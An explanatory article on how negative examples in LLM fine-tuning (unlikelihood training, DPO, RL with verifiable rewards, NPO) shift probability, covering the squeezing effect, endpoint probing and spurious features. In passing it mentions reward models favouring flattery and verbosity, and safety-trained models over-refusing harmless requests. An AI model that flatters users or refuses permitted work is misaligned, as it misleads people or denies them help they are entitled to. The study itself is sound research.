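# Does pushing down wrong answers teach a model why they were wrong?

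## What does it mean to push down a wrong answer, and what would show that the model learned why it was wrong?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is the longest stage, and then use later stages to change which of its possible answers it tends to give. Many of these later stages use negative examples, which are answers that a person or an automatic check has judged wrong, unsafe, or worse than another answer. Training then makes these rejected answers less probable. Researchers call this negative learning, and *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) defines it broadly as reducing the likelihood of selected outputs. Developers use it to remove private or copyrighted text from a model, to fit a model to human preferences, and to improve its reasoning. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026)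 describes a typical recent sequence, with a short run of preference training on pairs of answers and then several runs of reinforcement learning.

A negative example usually comes without an explanation of what was wrong. The model might learn the cause of the error, or it might only learn to avoid words, formats or topics that happened to occur in the rejected answer, and on familiar questions the two outcomes can look alike. Researchers disagree about what negative learning does in general. Wang and colleagues list accounts of it as forgetting, as regularisation (a restraint that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely) and as an indirect way of steering the model toward other answers.

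### How an answer gets its probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and whatever part of the answer already exists, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The program that runs the model picks a token, appends it and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

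$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The product shrinks quickly as an answer gets longer, so thirty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each make an answer with a probability of about 0.04. Training mostly works with the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum with one term per token. The gradient of that logarithm lists how fast it rises as each parameter increases. Adding a small multiple of the gradient to the parameters makes the answer more probable. Subtracting it, which is called a negative update, makes the answer less probable.

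*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) contains a word problem about how many apples Alice has if she starts with 3, buys 2 more and gives 1 to her friend. The right answer is 4. Suppose a model writes: "Alice starts with 3 apples. She buys 2 more, so 3 + 2 = 5. She gives 1 to her friend, so 5 + 1 = 6. She has 6 apples." Suppose also that after "so 5" the model gave the plus sign a probability of 0.60, the minus sign 0.35 and everything else 0.05. The log-probability of a token changes with its own logit at the rate $1-p$, which is 0.4 for the plus sign. A negative update of size 0.5, applied directly to the logits, therefore lowers the plus sign's logit by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and raises the others slightly. The plus sign's probability drops from 0.60 to about 0.51, and the other tokens gain the nine points it loses.

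Real training changes the logits only indirectly, by changing parameters that also produce the logits for every other prompt. Making one plus sign less likely therefore also shifts what the model will write about marbles or train tickets, by amounts that nobody chose. These shared parameters are the only way a negative example can teach the model anything beyond that example.

### Four ways to push it down

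The simplest method takes ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of given example answers, and flips the sign. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, did this to chatbots that could produce insults. With $y^-$ for the rejected answer, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

In the same year, *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) proposed a closely related penalty to reduce repetition, which minimises $-\log(1-p)$ for single unwanted tokens. When the paper's model always took the most probable next token, 43 percent of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, against 0.5 percent in human writing. In one version of the method, the unwanted tokens were all those that had already occurred in the passage, apart from the true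 next word, so nobody had to judge which tokens were wrong. As $p$ approaches zero, the push on the token's logit also approaches zero under the unlikelihood loss, but stays near full strength under the plain penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, uses pairs. Each training item holds a prompt, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, and the loss is

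$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, $\beta$ controls how far training may drift from that copy, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer's probability rises relative to the rejected one's, with both measured against the frozen copy. Its gradient pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, and pushes harder when the model still ranks the pair in the wrong order.

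In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the model writes its own attempts and an automatic check scores each one +1 or −1. Zhu and colleagues split this objective in two. The negative half minimises the total probability of wrong answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y:\, r(x,y)=-1} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

where $r$ is the score and $\mathbb{E}_x$ the average over prompts. Every token of an answer receives the same score. In Alice's case the perfectly good "3 + 2 = 5" gets the same −1 as the step that goes wrong. Two things soften this. In the token-level analysis that Zhu and colleagues give, the push on a token's logit is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so tokens of which the model was nearly certain hardly move. And PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates a baseline that spreads credit and blame more finely over the tokens.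 What it assigns to each token is still only a number.

The fourth method exists to make models forget. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, started from the plain penalty and found that it wrecks the model: the loss has no lower limit, the parameters run away, and the output turns to gibberish. They took the DPO loss, struck out the preferred answer and arrived at

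$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

At the start of training, this method pushes the rejected answer down exactly as hard as the plain penalty does. The push weakens as that answer becomes much less likely than it was under the frozen copy of the model. On a test with biographies of 200 invented authors, earlier methods struggled to make a model forget a tenth of the biographies, while this method achieved reasonable results when the model had to forget half.

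In all four methods, training uses very little information about the mistake: the answer's membership in a list, its order relative to another answer, or a minus one. If one grader rejected Alice's solution for the sign error and another rejected it for its short sentences, the resulting updates would be identical. Some other methods do train on written critiques. The model may still be able to learn the reason without them, since a thousand rejected solutions that share a sign error and little else narrow down the possible causes a good deal. Image classifiers also learn from bare labels, sometimes rather well. But the model has to find the cause by comparing cases, and the formulas don't guarantee that it finds the right one.

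### A sentence punished word by word

Tianxing He and James Glass tested whether training small dialogue models against specific malicious sentences also suppressed similar ones. The models had been trained on technical-support chats, telephone conversations and film subtitles. The researchers listed 500 malicious sentences, such as "you are stupid", and used an algorithm to search for inputs that would make a model likely to produce each one. When the search succeeded, they trained the model to make that sentence less likely in response to that input, mixing in ordinary training on normal dialogue to preserve its abilities. For the model trained on telephone conversations, the share of listed sentences that the search could provoke fell from 27.8 to 3.8 percent. On a second list of similar sentences not used in training, it fell from 27.6 to 13.4 percent. When they added four machine-made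 paraphrases of each malicious sentence used in training, the second figure fell to 2.6 percent.

He and Glass took this as evidence that negative training generalises, and in a sense it does. But the first list had "you are stupid" and "you are broken", and the second had "you are so stupid" and "are you broken". A model that had only become less likely to write "stupid" and "broken" would also have improved on the second list.

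He and Glass's appendix suggests that pushing down a wrong answer doesn't teach a model which part was wrong. After training, almost every word of the malicious sentences had become less likely, though they argued that only the last three words of "i shall take my revenge" deserved the penalty. Frequent words such as "you" and "are" sometimes became less likely in ordinary text as well. In a companion experiment against boring replies, the end-of-sentence marker became less likely because every rejected reply contained it, and the model began to ramble ungrammatically. He and Glass fixed this by hand, exempting the most frequent words from the penalty and cutting the penalty on the end marker to a tenth. They thus supplied part of the missing reason themselves, by specifying that these words were not the problem. They left open whether negative training could ever teach a language generator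 "manners".

The models in the experiment had a single hidden layer of 600 units. A modern model has read far more text and may already represent something like rudeness, so the same updates could act on that representation instead of on the word "you". The experiment therefore shows what a model can do with a penalty when the reason is missing, but it does not settle what happens in current systems.

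### Core features, surface features and shortcuts

A core feature of an answer is one that makes it right or wrong, such as subtracting what Alice gives away. A surface feature only correlates with right or wrong answers in the training data. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* names verbosity, an agreeable tone and flattery of the user's opinions as surface features that correlate with human preference labels.

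Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, who call surface features "spurious", put the distinction into mathematics. They describe each answer by a list of numbers $\phi = [\phi_c; \phi_s]$, core features first, and assume that the preference depends on $\phi_c$ alone. For a simplified model whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of these features, up to a normalising term, the quantity inside the DPO loss becomes

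$$\beta\,\tilde\theta^{\top}\big[\phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)\big]$$

where $\tilde\theta$ records how far training has moved each feature's weight from its starting value. Core and surface features enter this sum on equal terms. If preferred answers are usually longer, a higher weight on length lowers the loss, whatever the graders had in mind.

A rule built on surface features is a shortcut, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network classified new pictures with the same layout very well, but did no better than chance once the positions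 changed, because it had learned to classify by position. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all fitted the training data, and testing on more pictures like these could not have shown which one the network was using.

A model could also learn a shortcut for Alice's problem. Suppose that in every training problem with the word "gives", somebody ends up with less. A model that learned to subtract whenever "gives" appears would then make none of these sign errors on the training set, and its rising score would not show whether it had learned the shortcut or the arithmetic.

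### Five tests

We can test whether a model "understands" why an answer was wrong only if we specify what the model would do if it understood. We can replace the word with five observations, each comparing the model before and after training on Alice's rejected solution, or on many like it.

The same mistake in other words should also become rarer. "Five apples, and one for her friend makes six" repeats the sign error but shares little wording with the original. An experimenter can compute the probability of such rewordings before and after training, or sample a few hundred solutions and count the sign errors. He and Glass's second list was a test of this sort, and its weakness shows that the rewordings must share as few words as possible with the rejected answer. Otherwise, a model that has only learned to avoid those words will pass.

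Right answers that resemble the rejected one should remain as likely as before. If the story is changed so that the friend gives Alice 1 apple, "5 + 1 = 6. She has 6 apples" is correct. The equation was true all along, but it didn't fit the original story. A model that has learned to avoid "5 + 1 = 6" fails here, and so does one that subtracts whenever a story contains "gives". In safety training, the equivalent failure is over-refusal, when a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

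When training makes a wrong answer less likely, other responses become more likely, ideally the right answer. The probability on 6 may move to 4, which is correct. It may also move to 5, if the model now ignores the gift altogether, or to a vague reply with no number. An experimenter who only checks that 6 has become rare would count all of these as success. Tracking the right answer and the most likely wrong ones separately would distinguish these outcomes.

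Another test is to show the model a pupil's solution in which Ben has 9 marbles, loses 4, and "so 9 + 4 = 13", and ask which step is wrong and why. Picking out the addition and explaining that losing marbles leaves fewer is a different skill from not making the error, and a model can have either skill without the other. Rafailov and colleagues rely on this difference when they motivate DPO, saying that a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes in order to correct them, but should still write code the way good programmers do. The model's explanation needs to be compared with the one it gave before the penalty, because many models could already explain Ben's mistake, and in that case the explanation doesn't show what the penalty taught.

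Finally, the improvement should hold in settings that differ systematically from the training data. For the Alice example, that means bank balances, passengers leaving a bus, a longer story with three gifts, or the same story in Spanish. The best versions of this test break a correlation that held in training. Moya and colleagues did this with safety data, in which the preferred answer was always the safe one. The safe answer usually contained more emojis than the unsafe one in training, but fewer in the test. They trained a small Llama model with DPO and added 500 randomly chosen corrective pairs, in which two equally good answers differed only in their emojis. The model's accuracy on the reversed data was 59.3 percent, where chance is about 50 percent. With 500 better-chosen pairs, it was 68.4 percent.

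## Where does the probability go when an answer is pushed down?

When a rejected token loses probability, other tokens gain it. For a single negative update, the softmax formula determines exactly which ones.

### One negative update

Take the plain penalty, which lowers the logarithm of the rejected token's probability, at one position in the text. With a minus sign to mark the rejected token, this quantity is

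$$\log p_- = z_- - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

The term $z_-$ depends only on the rejected token's own logit. The sum depends on every logit, and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to $z_v$ is $e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is simply $p_v$. A step of size $\eta$ against the gradient therefore changes the logits like this:

$$z_v \leftarrow \begin{cases} z_v - \eta\,(1-p_v) & \text{if } v \text{ is the rejected token} \\ z_v + \eta\,p_v & \text{for every other token} \end{cases}$$

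The rejected token's logit falls in proportion to one minus its probability. Every other logit rises in proportion to its own token's probability, and the rises add up to the fall. These changes depend only on the model's current probabilities and which token was rejected, so they are the same whether or not any of the other tokens is correct.

Suppose the model has four options with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the step has size 1. Rejecting B lowers its logit by 0.7 and raises the others by 0.5, 0.15 and 0.05. Rejecting D lowers its logit by 0.95 and raises the others by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15. The softmax function then gives these probabilities:

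| Option | Before | After rejecting B | After rejecting D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.124 | 0.285 |
| C | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.122 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.014 |

In either case, only the favourite gains probability, which helps only if the favourite is right. Suppose the options are four possible answers to how many apples Alice has left, and the favourite, A, is the correct answer, 4. Rejecting B then raises the probability of the right answer from 0.50 to 0.69, and rejecting D raises it to 0.58. An observer could easily conclude that the model was learning to subtract.

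Now suppose A is 6, the result of the sign error, C is the correct answer, 4, and B and D are two other wrong numbers. The arithmetic stays the same. Rejecting B raises the probability of the sign error to 0.69 and makes the correct answer slightly less likely than before. Rejecting D raises the probability of the sign error to 0.58 and lowers that of the correct answer from 0.15 to 0.12. In both cases the grader correctly rejects a wrong answer, but the model becomes more likely to make the sign error, which the grader never saw.

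It may seem odd that C loses probability when its logit has risen. The softmax function multiplies each option's probability by $e$ to the power of its logit change, and then divides by the average of these factors, weighted by probability. After the rejection of B the average factor is 1.20. A has a factor of 1.65 and gains, while C has 1.16 and loses. After the rejection of D the average is 1.42, because D had too little probability for its fall to pull the average down, and even B, with 1.35, ends up losing. For very small steps the condition becomes simple. An option gains if its probability is above

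$$\sum_u p_u^2 - p_-$$

When B is rejected, this threshold is 0.065, so C would also gain a little if the step were smaller. When D is rejected, the threshold is 0.315, and only A's probability is above it.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this pattern the squeezing effect. They analysed a simplified model in which only the final layer learns, and proved that a negative update always lowers the probability of the rejected token and raises that of the most likely other token. The effect on the rest depends on the shape of the distribution, as the threshold shows. If all tokens are equally likely, the threshold is zero and all the others share the gain. If one token has a probability of 0.95 and the rejected token has almost none, the threshold is about 0.90, and only the most likely token can gain. Language models often produce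 distributions like this, because only a few of their many thousands of tokens make sense at each point.

Rejecting an answer that was already unlikely makes the squeezing worse. An unlikely token still gets almost the full push, but it has little probability to lose. When training rejects D in the example, A gains 7.9 percentage points, of which only 3.6 come from D and the rest from B and C. Ren and Sutherland showed the same effect with 50 options, a few of which were fairly likely. When they rejected the most likely option, its probability went to three other likely options. When they rejected an option with a probability of about 0.00001, the most likely option rose sharply and all the others fell, including those three.

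Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives an intuition for why the most likely token gains probability. A token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so an update can lower it by shrinking the numerator or enlarging the denominator. Raising the largest logit enlarges the denominator more than raising any other logit by the same amount, because the exponential function is steepest there. Strengthening the most likely token is therefore an efficient way to lower a rejected token's probability, whatever the most likely token is.

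Ren and Sutherland also looked for the effect in real language models. They used DPO to train models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs, and tracked the probabilities of several kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. The rejected answers, the preferred answers and rephrasings of both all became less likely. Similarity between the model's internal representations of the two answers can also lower the preferred one's probability. To find where the probability went, they added up the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in each preferred answer. Over eight passes through the data, this sum rose from −113 to −63, a larger rise than supervised fine-tuning had produced for the preferred answers themselves (−130 to −90). The tokens that gained were those the model already rated most likely, and a sequence of them is not necessarily a good answer.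 Ren and Sutherland suggest this may be why some models start to repeat phrases after preference training.

If unlikely rejected answers cause the trouble, making them more likely beforehand should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by fine-tuning a model on both the rejected and the preferred answers before applying DPO. Before DPO, the model's answers won 47 percent of comparisons against those of a normally trained model, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four passes of DPO, they won 69 percent, or 60 percent with Claude as the judge. The favourite tokens also gained probability more slowly. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the extra examples also gave the model twice as much text per pass before DPO, but the result is hard to explain if squeezing does no harm.

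DPO's push does weaken as the model learns to separate the two answers, but that separation is measured relative to the frozen copy, so at the start of training an already improbable answer gets the same push as a likely one. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, found that the push doesn't weaken enough in models that handle both images and text. They added a weight that shrinks toward zero as the model's average log-probability for a rejected answer's tokens falls. On MMBench, a broad test of such models, ordinary DPO left a 72-billion-parameter model at its original score of 84.9, while their method raised it to 89.6. Their method also changes the fine-tuning stage before DPO, but the weight was the main source of the gains in their ablations.

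### Penalising the probability instead of its logarithm

In their analysis of reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues penalise the probability of a wrong answer rather than its logarithm. The derivative of $p_-$ is $p_-$ times the derivative of $\log p_-$, so every logit change in the formula above is multiplied by $p_-$, while the direction of the update stays the same. Rejecting D now raises A only from 0.500 to 0.505 and lowers C only from 0.150 to 0.149. The worst squeezing comes from rejecting unlikely tokens, so this penalty largely avoids it. Zhu and colleagues reasonably describe the effect as a gentle reranking of the model's existing candidates. However, the reranking still depends on the model's prior probabilities, and the formula contains nothing about which candidate is right.

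The loss they trained with is slightly different. It divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model generated the attempt. At the first update after sampling, the two are equal, so the gradient of their ratio equals the gradient of the token's log probability. This gradient doesn't have the factor $p_-$, so an unlikely token gets the full push.

The method is then protected because the model generates the wrong answers itself. A token with a probability of 0.05 turns up in about one attempt in twenty, so training pushes unlikely tokens down at full strength, but rarely. Averaged over many attempts, the push is again scaled by the factor $p_-$. A fixed collection of bad answers written by people or by another model lacks this protection, because the same improbable answer may appear on every pass. The loss also stops pushing a token down once its probability has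 fallen 20 percent below its value at sampling.

### From one update to a whole run

A training run consists of many such updates, and each one changes the probabilities that determine the next. In the unlucky case described earlier, A is the sign error, C is correct and the other two answers are also wrong. Suppose that a checker always rejects whichever wrong answer is most likely, which is roughly what happens when the model's own attempts supply the negative examples. The first update cuts A to 0.32, leaving B in the lead with 0.43. The second pushes B down and A rises to 0.46, so the checker rejects A again, and then B. No update pushes C down, and after these four it leads with 0.40.

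Suppose instead that D is the only bad example in the training data, and that training rejects it four times. A's probability rises to 0.85 and C's falls to 0.03. In both runs, the update formula ignores which answers are correct. Correctness affects training only through the choice of what to reject, and rejecting D repeatedly gives the model no information about the error it is most likely to make.

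Most methods also raise some answers while lowering others, and the two pushes interact. If training raises C and rejects B at the same position with equal strength, the terms in $p_v$ cancel, and only the logits of B and C move. In the example, C rises from 0.15 to 0.38 while A falls only from 0.50 to 0.47, so the squeezing disappears. This seems to contradict what happens in DPO, and Ren explains the discrepancy by the length of real answers. If the preferred answer begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe", later tokens in the two answers follow different text. Each push then acts on a different distribution, and the cancellation weakens with every token.

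Ren tested this with a tiny model that predicts one of 16 tokens from the token before it. The training sequences were random, so they contained nothing to learn. Raising the probability of some sequences made the model's predictions flatter. When Ren also lowered the probability of an equal amount of random text, the predictions became more peaked, and so more confident, even though the pushes up and down were equally strong. Pushes up spread probability over many different tokens, while pushes down keep sending it to whichever tokens are already most likely.

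Updates on other prompts also affect where the probability goes, because they change the same parameters. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one training example on the others stays fairly stable during training. They checked this in their own experiments, but it may not hold in other settings. Effects that look harmless in one step may also add up over many. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, negative-only training improved mathematical accuracy, but performance declined noticeably when the training continued for hundreds of steps. Adding a small reward for right answers prevented the decline.

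### Looking back from the final model

Wang and colleagues argue that researchers have relied too heavily on the one-step result to explain methods such as DPO and PPO. Curves like those of Ren and Sutherland show how likely an answer is after all the pushes have acted together, so we can't tell from them how much the rejected answers contributed and how much the preferred ones did.

Their alternative, endpoint probing, starts from the end of a run. The researchers give the final model prompts that it did not train on and collect its answers, which they call endpoints. Then they return to copies of the model saved during training, and calculate for each copy whether the next update would make the endpoints more or less likely. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the negative log-probability of the endpoints, the score of a loss $\mathcal{L}$ at step $t$ is

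$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(\theta_t)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

The formula multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the products. A positive score means a small step to reduce $\mathcal{L}$ would also make the endpoints more likely. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, the score splits into one part for the push up and one for the push down. The score is an approximation for small steps, but in tests with DPO and PPO it tracked the real one-step change almost perfectly.

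An endpoint is simply what the model ended up writing, whether or not it was any good. A consistently positive score for the push down shows that rejecting answers steered the model toward a particular destination, which Wang and colleagues call target shaping. The destination could still be wrong. They found the following pattern:

| Training method | Prompts used for the endpoints | Effect of the push up | Effect of the push down |
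|---|---|---|---|
| Negative-only | reworded training prompts | (none) | toward the endpoints |
| DPO | familiar | toward | no clear effect |
| DPO, early in training | unfamiliar | toward | away |
| DPO, late in training | unfamiliar | away | toward |
| PPO and GRPO | not used in training | toward | away |

For the negative-only case, they used negative preference optimization to make two small Llama models forget 200 examples about invented authors. The score was positive at every checkpoint over the 70 updates. This is partly expected, because only pushes down could have moved each model to its endpoint. But early updates could still have moved the models in directions that later updates didn't continue, and this didn't happen. In this setting, the one-step account of redirected probability seems to extend to the whole run.

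With DPO, the results depended on the prompts. Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference pairs. For new prompts from the same collection, the steering came almost entirely from the preferred answers. For prompts from a different collection of requests for help, the preferred answers steered the model early in training and the rejected answers took over later. A smaller Qwen model showed a similar transition. Wang and colleagues suggest that rejected answers may help DPO carry over to prompts unlike its training data. That would matter a great deal for whether rejection teaches anything general, but the unfamiliar prompts still asked for the same broad kind of help, and agreement with the final model's answers doesn't show what the model learned from the rejections.

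A push away from the endpoints isn't necessarily harmful. When the researchers removed the push down early in DPO training, or the push up late in training, the model won fewer comparisons, even though each push was moving it away from the endpoints at that stage. They conclude that each push restrains the other, much as regularisation would. They also tried a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the preferred answers to the rejected ones, and it beat ordinary DPO on all three models they tested.

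In reinforcement learning, the push down never steadily moved the model toward the endpoints. Wang and colleagues tested PPO on the same two base models, and GRPO on a Gemma model learning to call software functions. GRPO is a related algorithm that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same prompt. The push up consistently moved the model toward the endpoints and the push down consistently moved it away, so the two nearly cancelled. With PPO, the combined updates were not small, but they were almost at right angles to the direction of the final answers.

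We wouldn't have expected this from the four-option example, where rejecting the wrong leaders helped the eventual winner throughout. The difference is probably because real answers are longer. The model's own rejected attempt shares many words and steps with the answers it will eventually give, so pushing it down makes those answers less likely too. "Rejected" also means something weaker here, because these algorithms push down whatever scores below expectation, which can include attempts that are merely worse than their neighbours. Wang and colleagues think that the push down keeps the model exploring alternatives when it would otherwise settle early on one kind of answer. Their measurements are consistent with this, but they acknowledge that the scores alone can't show whether the model finds better answers as a result.

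## How much does a rejection say about the cause of the error?

A rejection rules out one answer, and the value of that depends on how many others were possible. If there are $K$ equally likely answers and exactly one is right, a learner gains $\log_2 \frac{K}{K-1}$ bits of information from finding out that a particular answer is wrong. Finding out which answer is right is worth $\log_2 K$ bits. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

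| Possible answers | Bits from "not this one" | Bits from "this one" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.415 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.152 | 3.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 9.97 |

With two options, ruling one out is as good as naming the other. With 1,000, it is worth about a seven-thousandth as much.

Some answers are more likely than others, so some rejections provide more information. Rejecting an answer to which the model gave probability $p$ provides $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits, which is 1.3 bits when $p$ is 0.6 but only 0.000014 bits when $p$ is 0.00001. Rejecting the improbable answers that cause the worst squeezing therefore provides almost no information about which answer is right.

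The cause of the error is a separate unknown, and a rejection can be more informative about it. Suppose a fault could be any one of 1,000 features, and each answer has about 100 of them. One rejection rules out the 900 features that the answer lacks, which provides 3.3 bits of information. If a second rejected answer has the same fault and otherwise unrelated features, about 11 candidates remain, and after a third, about two. A learner that reasoned by elimination could therefore find the cause from a handful of rejections, but only if the other features vary independently of the fault. A feature that appears with the fault in every rejected answer can be ruled out only by a right answer that also has that feature.

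### Learning from "not this one"

Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Complementary Labels*, studied classifiers that learn only from rejections. Each training picture comes with a complementary label, which names one class that the picture does not belong to, such as "not a 3". They assumed that the label is equally likely to be any of the $K-1$ wrong classes. Pictures of threes then collect every label except "not a 3", and a classifier can work out the class from the label that never appears. Under this assumption, they could express the ordinary classification risk $R(f)$ of a classifier $f$ using complementary labels alone:

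$$R(f) = (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar{\mathcal{L}}(f(x), \bar y)\big] - M_1 + M_2$$

Here $\bar y$ is the excluded class, $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is a loss that is large when the classifier chooses that class, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ are constants. With enough data, training on rejections leads to the same classifier as training on ordinary labels. The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of classes, because the factor $K-1$ also magnifies the noise in the estimate. In an experiment with 500 pictures of each handwritten digit, accuracy was about 95 percent with three digits to tell apart and between 56 and 59 percent with ten.

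Ishida and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label directly, using $K-1$ times as many complementary labels as ordinary ones. On one dataset of handwritten digits with ten classes, about 72 ordinary labels per class gave an accuracy of 61.7 percent, and about 647 complementary labels per class gave 41.1 percent. Using both gave 66.9 percent, so the rejections still helped. Nine rejections may not have made up for one ordinary label because nine rejections of nine different pictures provide only 9 × 0.152 = 1.37 bits in total, while one ordinary label provides 3.32. Nine different rejections of the same picture would provide the full 3.32 bits, because they would leave only one class.

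In *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018), Ishida, Niu and colleagues extended the method to any loss function and any model. In *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (2019), Feng, Kaneko and colleagues allowed several rejections per picture and found that treating them as a set worked better than splitting them into separate examples. Reinforcement learning also often produces several rejected attempts at the same problem.

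The assumption about how labels arise does not hold for language models, though. A classifier can learn the right class because every wrong class is eventually labeled as wrong, leaving only the right one. A language model has an enormous number of possible answers, and graders only see the few that somebody wrote or the model sampled. If an answer has never been rejected, that is most likely because no grader has seen it.

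### What negative examples add to positive ones

Negative examples look more useful in learning theory. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a game in which an adversary secretly chooses a language, meaning a set of strings, from a known collection and lists its members one by one, in any order. The learner guesses the language after each string, and succeeds if it eventually guesses the right language and never changes its guess again.

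*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses sets of integers to show how the learner can fail. In a simplified version, the secret set is either all the integers or all those from some starting point upward. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upward". The learner must eventually guess this, because it could be the right answer. The adversary then adds −1 and continues the list until the learner guesses "from −1 upward". If this continues forever, the list includes every integer and the learner never stops changing its guess. A single negative example would have prevented this. If the learner knew that −6 was not in the set, it could rule out "all the integers" and would have at most six starting points left.

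Gold proved that the same holds for much richer collections. As *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* recounts, a learner can identify any regular or context-free language (two standard classes of formal grammar) from positive and negative examples together, but not from positive examples alone. Both kinds of example are enough for every countable collection of languages. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) adds that when the examples are drawn at random, the learner's chance of error can fall exponentially as the number of examples grows.

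Producing correct strings from a language is easier than identifying the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for any countable collection of infinite languages, a learner that sees only positive examples from an unknown language in the collection can eventually reach a point after which every string it produces is new and belongs to that language. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that a generator only needs to stay inside some safe part of the language, while identification requires its complete boundary. A model could therefore learn to give right answers from right answers alone, without learning the boundary between right and wrong answers.

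Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, applied this to false statements by treating the set of all true statements as the secret language. They asked whether a detector could eventually decide if a given model ever produces anything outside that set. They proved that this is exactly as hard as identifying the language, so it is impossible for most collections of languages if the detector sees only true statements. If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, detection is possible for every countable collection.

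These results are good evidence that negative examples contain information that positive examples lack. But they assume that every possible string eventually appears with a correct label and that the learner has unlimited time. They also let the learner check a list of candidate rules against all the labels so far, which gradient updates don't do. Preference training uses a finite set of pairs, and many different rules fit any finite set.

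### Which part of the answer was to blame

One label covers a whole rejected answer, and in the simplified model described earlier, DPO can lower its loss through surface features as well as core ones. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) calculated how much weight the surface features get, assuming the weights change only a little during training.

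For each pair, let $\Delta\phi$ be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected one's. Training comes to rest where

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}]$$

The vector $\mu$ contains the average difference in each feature, and the matrix $\Sigma$ contains the average products of these differences. With one core feature $c$ and one surface feature $s$, the weight on the surface feature is

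$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

and exchanging $c$ and $s$ gives the weight on the core feature. A surface feature can pick up weight in two ways. Preferred answers may simply have more of it on average, so that $\mu_s$ is not zero. It may also vary together with the core feature, so that $\Sigma_{cs}$ is not zero, and then some of the weight meant for the core feature leaks into it. The two effects can have opposite signs, but they cancel only in special cases.

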